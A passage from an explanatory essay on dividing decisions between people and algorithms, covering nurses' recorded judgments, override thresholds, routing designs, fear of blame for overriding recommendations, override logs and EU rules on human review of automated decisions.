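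If the manager alone can know the neighbourhood's tastes, the café is useless to headquarters without the manager. Giving headquarters ownership would weaken the manager's incentive without changing headquarters' own. The manager should therefore own the café, which is Hayek's conclusion.

Once headquarters can obtain a record of those tastes, it can own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate all the cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

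λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of people's effort, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that a manager could achieve alone. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 4.8 if headquarters can process information from only 25 cafés, but by just over 1.2 if it can process information from all of them. AI therefore favours headquarters both by making local knowledge transferable and by raising K.

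Their historical examples fit this pattern. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. But it used sales and customer numbers, which are easy to record. It is less clear that the same will happen with a nurse's sense that something is wrong.

CONCERN also moved the nurse's knowledge to other people without moving the nurse's job to a headquarters, whereas in the model the two move together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that information can also flow outward from the centre, and that control may stay local if people on the spot can use the centre's knowledge. A café manager who can see the whole chain's data might then decide better than headquarters, as long as coordination between cafés matters little.

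### Analysts who gained more from better information

Recording more does not always favour machines. In *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?*, Ye (2025) found that machines did worse relative to financial analysts in countries with plentiful, reliable data. Each time an analyst in one of 47 stock markets forecast a company's earnings for the coming year, Ye had a machine-learning model forecast the same figure using data available on that date. In the United States, the analyst was closer in about 85 to 90 percent of cases.

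The analysts' advantage was greater in countries with better information. In countries that scored 20 points higher on a 100-point measure of data services, analysts beat the machine about 6 percentage points more often. The rate at which analysts beat the machine fell by about half a percentage point a year.

Ye's explanation is that open, well-documented markets also offer more context, such as what managers intend to do with a large cash balance, and that analysts can interpret it. The machines could not use this context because Ye gave them only structured data (company accounts, market prices and economic statistics) and no text. Better information therefore widened the analysts' dataset more than the machines', and the result does not show how a language model would perform if it could read the same reports and announcements.

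One of the study's findings is harder to explain this way. After countries adopted international accounting standards, which make company accounts easier to compare, the machines beat the analysts less often, even though the change should have improved the machines' data. Ye thinks the analysts were better at working out what the new figures meant. Another possibility is that the machines, which were trained on the previous five years of data, were still relying on accounts prepared under the old rules.

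### Cost, consent and candour

The work of recording observations is less of a barrier than it used to be. Some earlier methods added to nurses' paperwork by asking them to rate their worry separately, whereas CONCERN uses entries they already make. Recording speech can still take a lot of work, at least in research. In a 2026 plan for detecting early dementia from home-care conversations, *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia*, both patient and nurse must consent, and a trained assistant attends to operate the equipment. Software that already records conversations to write the notes would remove much of that work.

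Legal limits remain even when technology gets cheaper. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention privacy laws, restrictions on using data for a new purpose, and rules that require human oversight in health, finance and criminal justice. Technical measures can help with some of these. For example, Shashikumar and colleagues ran their language model inside the hospital's own secure system, so patients' notes never left it. This solves a data-sharing problem, but it doesn't help where the law forbids collecting the data or the patient refuses.

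People may also say less when they know they are being recorded. A patient might admit to heavy drinking in private but not on a recording. This effect is hard to measure because unrecorded conversations leave no transcript to compare. In the emergency departments with AI note-taking, patients gave clinicians higher ratings for listening. That suggests the tool did not make the conversations worse, but it does not show that patients were as frank as they would have been without it.

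Staff who know how a score works can try to influence it. A nurse who wants a doctor to come quickly could make a few extra entries to turn the patient's score red. At first this might help, by giving worried nurses another way to ask for attention, but if it became a habit, red scores would mean less. The trial is somewhat reassuring, because the care teams could see the scores for a year and deaths still fell. A hospital that judged its nurses by the same scores would give them a much stronger reason to manipulate the scores.

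### Bias in what people write

A written impression can be as prejudiced as an unwritten one. How much the prejudice distorts a prediction depends partly on what the algorithm is trained to predict. Suppose nurses describe some patients as "difficult" for reasons unrelated to their health. A model trained to predict deaths would learn to give the word little weight, but one trained to predict which patients doctors send to intensive care might learn to repeat the prejudice, just as the model of bail judges learned to predict detention from defendants' faces.

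Even a model trained on deaths can be biased, because bias can also affect how much people record. If nurses check one group of patients less often than another that is equally ill, the same number of entries indicates a higher risk in the neglected group, and a model that treats all patients alike would underestimate that risk. Rossetti and colleagues corrected CONCERN's scores for demographic biases, but such a correction requires knowing which groups the bias affects, and it cannot recover what nobody checked about an individual patient.

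### Signals that depend on the people

Once a doctor records that a patient takes blood thinners, an algorithm can use that fact without further input from the doctor. But a nurse's worry changes from hour to hour, and CONCERN can detect it only while nurses are there to act on it. As Rossetti told Columbia University Irving Medical Center, the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" of nurses. If a hospital cut nursing staff because CONCERN predicted well, it would lose the information those predictions depend on.

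The signal can also weaken while the nurses remain, if they lose some of their freedom to decide what to record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. Nurses make extra entries for 80 of those 100, and for 90 of the other 900. A patient with extra entries then has a 47 percent chance of deteriorating. Now suppose the hospital requires extra entries for a random half of all patients and leaves the other half to the nurses' judgment. About 90 of the 100 will have extra entries, but so will about 495 of the 900, and the chance falls to 15 percent. The record is longer and more complete, but an extra entry is now much weaker evidence of what the nurse thinks.

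Automatic monitors could have a similar effect by recording vital signs without a nurse. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to respond by adding more comments to the readings, and plan to adapt the model. But if AI also drafts the comments, a comment may no longer show that a nurse thought something was important. A language model could still find the text useful, so hospitals may gain information from automatic notes even as they lose that evidence of a nurse's judgment.

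Predictions that rely on people's actions can also change those actions. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that models using inputs such as vital-sign checks may create feedback loops. A nurse who sees a green score might check the patient less often, which would help keep the score green. A red score might lead to treatment that saves the patient, and a model later retrained on that case could learn that frequent checks are a sign of safety. To guard against this, a hospital would have to record what its staff saw and did, and some nurses would have to keep judging patients before seeing the score.

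## Designing who decides: routing, limits on overrides and checks

Even a hospital that records most of what its nurses notice has to decide what to do when someone disagrees with the algorithm's score. It could let staff override the score freely, restrict who may override it and when, or take some decisions away from staff. The choice depends on how often the overrides would be right.

### When overrides pay

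In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects a mistake by the algorithm or makes a new one. If 40 out of 100 overrides are right, they correct 40 mistakes and make 60, which leaves 20 more mistakes than if people had always deferred to the algorithm. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides do more good than harm only if more than half of them are right. People can achieve that even when the algorithm is right 95 percent of the time, but only by picking out cases where it is much less reliable than usual.

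The threshold moves when one mistake is worse than the other. An override is worth making if its chance of being right is greater than

harm if the override is wrong / (harm if the override is wrong + harm it prevents if right).

Suppose an unnecessary test does one unit of harm and a missed illness does nine. The table shows what happens if 40 out of 100 overrides are right.

| Override | Share that must be right | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Result |
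|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor tests a patient the algorithm would send home | More than 10% | 360 | 60 | 300 better |
| Doctor sends home a patient the algorithm would test | More than 90% | 40 | 540 | 500 worse |

This doctor should be free to add tests but not to cancel them, so a hospital should count the two kinds of override separately. The 10 percent threshold is also harder to meet than it looks. If the algorithm's probabilities are accurate and its cutoff already reflects these costs, every patient it would send home has a risk below 10 percent, so a doctor who picked some of them at random for testing would not meet the threshold.

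### What happened in a hundred experiments

In most experiments that pair people with AI, the person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse).

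The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI to begin with. In those cases it beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One of the experiments found both patterns with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
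| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people overrode the AI's answers, they added a net four mistakes per 100 hotel reviews but removed a net 17 per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

These results are compatible with the worked example at the start, in which a formula combined an algorithm's prediction with a less accurate person's and the result was better than the algorithm's alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person combined the two instead. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

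Results varied a lot between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, combinations in which a human makes the final choice will now more often do worse than the AI alone. The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks such as writing, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better than either alone, although that gain was not statistically significant by itself.

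Only three of the experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so they provide little evidence about whether dividing the work is better.

### Automating some or all of the decisions

A Minneapolis Fed article describes four arrangements identified by Albright. They range from giving people no information from an algorithm to having rules based on the algorithm determine the outcome. In the two between, people see either a prediction or a prediction with a recommendation.

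Full automation makes sense if people have no useful private information, or if letting them use it does more harm than good. In the model by Amin and colleagues, automation eventually becomes the best choice at every level of overlap if the algorithm keeps improving and people get no better at using it. People may still know something the algorithm does not, but the benefit of that knowledge can become smaller than the harm from double-counting.

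Routing, a less drastic option, sends some cases to the algorithm and the rest to a person. This assumes that the recorded information shows where a person is likely to help. In the 2024 study by Alur and colleagues, one cautious policy for the patients with bleeding in the gut automated only the group with the highest predicted risk, about 7.6 percent of patients. The doctors had admitted everyone in that group, so automation would not have changed any decisions. A hospital could start by automating decisions for groups like this, where people's discretion makes no difference.

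Sending a case to only the person or only the algorithm can waste information, however. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that neither a doctor nor an algorithm can diagnose alone with enough confidence. Suppose 1 percent of patients have it, and treatment is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 50 percent. The doctor notices a sign that multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability to 17 percent. The algorithm detects separate evidence of the same strength. Neither finding alone justifies treatment, but together they raise the probability to 80 percent. Routing therefore works best when the person and the algorithm are good at different cases, and works badly when they have different evidence about the same case.

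### Choosing a design from a few measurements

An organisation cannot test every way of dividing cases between people and an algorithm. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show how to choose one by measuring how often the algorithm gives each probability and how often people are right after seeing it. People should decide the cases with probabilities at which they are right more often than the algorithm, and the algorithm should decide the rest.

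They tried this with online participants who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, whereas participants could search the web, which gave them private information. From about 45,000 answers, the researchers estimated how accurate people were at each probability. The table gives three examples.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right |
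|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 33 and 69 percent, and worse outside that range. The researchers used these estimates to predict the accuracy of several designs, then tested the designs on new participants.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
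| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, and people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Routing did better than the AI alone, which was right 73.3 percent of the time, and better than leaving every decision to people. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they received made no detectable difference, because a probability near 50 percent gave them little information.

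Participants lost accuracy mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. Correcting this would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have added only 0.1. By contrast, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment underused the AI but were not overconfident.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the algorithm shows them. This is doubtful when the person and the algorithm share a lot of evidence, because what the probability adds then depends on what the person has already noticed. They shared little in the fact-checking experiment, where the correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was at most 0.20 among true statements and among false ones. A hospital where both read the same X-ray would need to test the predicted design before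 relying on it, although the radiology study also assigned few cases to radiologists who could see the algorithm's prediction. The method also requires the correct answer for each case, which a bail court does not have for the people it detains.

The method let the researchers estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting more people. By 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone with web access, was right 86.4 percent of the time. The best design would still send 13.9 percent of statements to people, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-4o, but this would improve accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people decided everything after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. Participants had an advantage over GPT-4o because they could search the web, but Sol could search too.

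### Letting only some people override

An organisation could also decide which people to trust, rather than which cases to send them. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, tried this using records of free pre-pregnancy check-ups in China, where doctors had judged which couples were at high risk of an abnormal birth. They replaced all of a doctor's decisions with the algorithm's if the doctor's record was credibly worse than the algorithm's, and otherwise kept the doctor's decisions.

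By this test, the algorithm outperformed 46.1 percent of the doctors. On a separate set of cases, combining the algorithm with the remaining doctors gave a detection rate for abnormal births 46.6 percent higher, and a false alarm rate 10.1 percent lower, than the doctors alone. This policy assumes that certain doctors have private information, rather than that doctors have it in certain cases. It discards whatever the replaced doctors knew, but a version that chose between doctor and algorithm case by case did no better.

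Feng and colleagues compare each doctor with the algorithm separately because averaging doctors who differ in caution can make them look worse than they are. Suppose an algorithm can detect 50 percent of risky pregnancies with false alarms for 10 percent of healthy ones, 75 percent with false alarms for 30 percent, or 90 percent with false alarms for 50 percent. A relaxed doctor matches the first result and a cautious doctor matches the third. On average, they detect 70 percent with false alarms for 30 percent. The algorithm detects 75 percent at that false alarm rate, so it seems better than the doctors even though each doctor matches it at their own level of caution.

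Judging people individually requires long records. The typical doctor in the study had about 400 diagnoses. If 5 percent of those pregnancies ended badly, the doctor's detection rate would depend on 20 cases. A doctor who truly detects half of all risky pregnancies could easily score from 30 to 70 percent on 20 cases.

Overrides raise the same problem. If 100 people override at random and are right half the time, about 25 of them will be right in at least 12 of their first 20 overrides. A manager who gave special authority to everyone with a success rate of at least 60 percent would give it to these 25 people, who were only lucky. The next table shows how many overrides are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting that someone is right more than half the time, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

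| Share of overrides that are really right | Overrides needed | Cases needed if the person overrides 15% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 5,200 |
| 60% | 190 | 1,300 |
| 70% | 47 | 310 |

Only people who are much better or much worse than the threshold can be identified quickly. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city averaged about 600 cases each, too few to reliably identify the one in ten who beat the score. A sensible rule would give everyone the same authority at first and change it only after strong evidence, giving little weight to a few striking successes or failures.

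A doctor's warning may also lead to treatment that prevents an abnormal birth, and the record then shows a false alarm. Scoring doctors on these records would penalise those whose warnings did the most good.

### Limits on adjustments and asking for observations first

When a decision is a number, such as a sales forecast or a credit limit, an organisation can cap how far people may change it. This protects against wild guesses, but it works well only if private information never justifies a larger change. Suppose software forecasts sales of 1,000 units, and a planner knows that a customer who usually buys 400 has gone bankrupt. Under a 10 percent cap, the planner can lower the forecast only to 900, which is 300 too high.

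In demand planning, large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm, which favours something closer to a minimum size for adjustments than a cap. A company could block small changes and allow large ones only if the planner names a specific event that the software does not know about.

Another option is to ask for the person's observation before showing them the score, and have a model estimate from past cases how much the observation should count. This assumes that people are better at noticing facts than at weighing them, which fits much of the evidence from bail and hiring. Alur and colleagues prove that their method of adding human judgement to predictions also works with richer input, such as a doctor's free-text notes, provided a model can turn the notes into well-calibrated predictions.

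Another advantage of asking people first is that they have not yet seen the AI's answer, which can reduce their effort. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who saw the AI's probability put in about 10 percent less effort, measured by time spent and use of outside sources. The effect on the quality of what they found out was small. But where people get their private information from a careful examination, even a modest loss of effort could remove the reason for involving them.

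Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that a statistical formula combining participants' assessments with the AI's would be right 75.3 percent of the time, barely more than the 74.9 percent from routing. This small gain is weak evidence against asking people first, because participants gave their assessments after seeing the AI's probability, and gave a single number instead of saying what they had found. The researchers also warn that people may exaggerate if they know a formula will use their answer. A doctor who wants a patient admitted could report 95 percent instead of 70, but would find it harder to exaggerate a specific fact that someone else can check.

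If people make the final decision, listing the algorithm's inputs beside its score is a simple way to show them what the score leaves out. Similar information reduced errors by a quarter in the experiment on predicting demand.

### Recommendations people are afraid to reject

Letting people override an algorithm has little effect if they fear being blamed for doing so. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models decisions in which a mistake is worse for the person who makes it if they went against a recommendation.

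Suppose that wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. A judge who cares only about these losses releases anyone with a risk of up to 50 percent. Now suppose the judge also suffers a personal loss of 2 for a bad release that goes against a recommendation to detain. When the recommendation is to detain, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 25 percent. If the judge learns something in court and correctly concludes that it lowers such a defendant's risk from 60 to 40 percent, the judge ought to release them but still detains them, because 40 percent is above the new threshold.

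The fear is likely to work mainly in one direction, because selective labels hide unnecessary detentions from the public as well as from researchers.

In this model, a recommendation can make decisions worse than no recommendation would. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving the feared recommendation less often, or letting the algorithm answer "don't know" when it is unsure. If the algorithm shows a risk score, it could withhold scores in the middle range, where the person's own information is most likely to matter. They also show that the best cutoff for a recommendation generally differs from the best one for an automatic decision, because the person will add their own information to a recommendation. A court that reuses an automatic rule's cutoff for advice may therefore give poor advice.

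With a "don't know" option that carries no blame, a designer can always do at least as well as the better of the person and the algorithm alone. If the algorithm always returns "don't know", the person decides as before. If it always recommends its choice, the result is at least as good as the algorithm alone, because the person overrides it only when the expected benefit justifies the added risk of blame. But this guarantee assumes that people judge the odds correctly, and the bail studies suggest that many do not. Some fear of overriding could improve the decisions of judges whose overrides mostly make things worse.

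Some evidence suggests that judges respond to blame. Albright's natural experiment was consistent with lenient recommendations protecting judges from liability. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before competitive partisan elections. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct before trial changed little, so the extra caution had no obvious benefit. Fear of blame is the more likely explanation, because an approaching election gives a judge no new information about a defendant.

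### Keeping a log of overrides

If people record why they overrode the algorithm, we can apply the break-even rule to each kind of reason. In this invented log, half of the 200 overrides were right, so overriding seems to have made no difference.

| Reason given | Overrides | Right | Effect on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact missing from the record | 50 | 40 | 30 fewer |
| A different view of recorded facts | 80 | 32 | 16 more |
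| A general impression | 70 | 28 | 14 more |

If the organisation allowed overrides only when the algorithm was missing a fact, it would make 30 fewer mistakes than if everyone deferred. It can also use the log to see which facts are worth adding to the algorithm's inputs. But once people know which reason the organisation accepts, they may start giving it for every override, so someone has to check a sample of the claims.

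A log is incomplete when an override prevents the outcome from being observed. An employer that rejects applicants against an algorithm's advice could interview a random few of them anyway, much as the résumé-screening experiment did. A court cannot release people at random, but it can compare judges who handle similar cases. Where neither is possible, the swap test can at least show whether decisions contain information that the record lacks, as long as outcomes are known for enough matching cases.

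Audits can create the fear that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. If managers review only overrides that ended badly, staff will learn that deferring is safer for them. A fairer audit would review a random sample of all decisions, including those in which someone followed a recommendation they knew was bad. It would also judge people on what they knew at the time.

### Human review in EU law

Some organisations must involve a person whether or not it improves accuracy. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent,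 the organisation must at least let people have a person intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Having a person merely approve the output does not satisfy this rule. Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

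Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The requirement was originally due to apply to these uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest, so organisations need to check which date is in force.

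Neither article requires the reviewer to know anything that the algorithm does not. A reviewer who has only the algorithm's data can rarely make a good algorithm more accurate. In the worked example's terms, this reviewer sees only X and adds noise. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky discuss an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people had no information that the AI lacked, and conclude that automation would have done better than even the best combination of people and AI.

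Such a reviewer can still be useful if the algorithm is badly built or leaves out something that should count, such as the harm detention would do to a defendant's child. A reviewer may also notice an impossible figure. But spotting a wrong figure that looks plausible usually requires another source, such as the records that child-protection workers could check in Allegheny County.

The right to express a point of view may therefore improve accuracy more than the review itself, because it can bring in new facts. Suppose a lender's algorithm rejects someone over a missed payment that was the bank's mistake. A reviewer who rereads the credit file will see the same missed payment and probably reach the same decision. If the applicant can explain what happened, the reviewer gains private information, although the applicant has a reason to tell a convenient story. A reviewer with the time to ask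 for a letter from the bank, and the authority to approve the loan on the strength of it, can correct a mistake that the algorithm could not detect.
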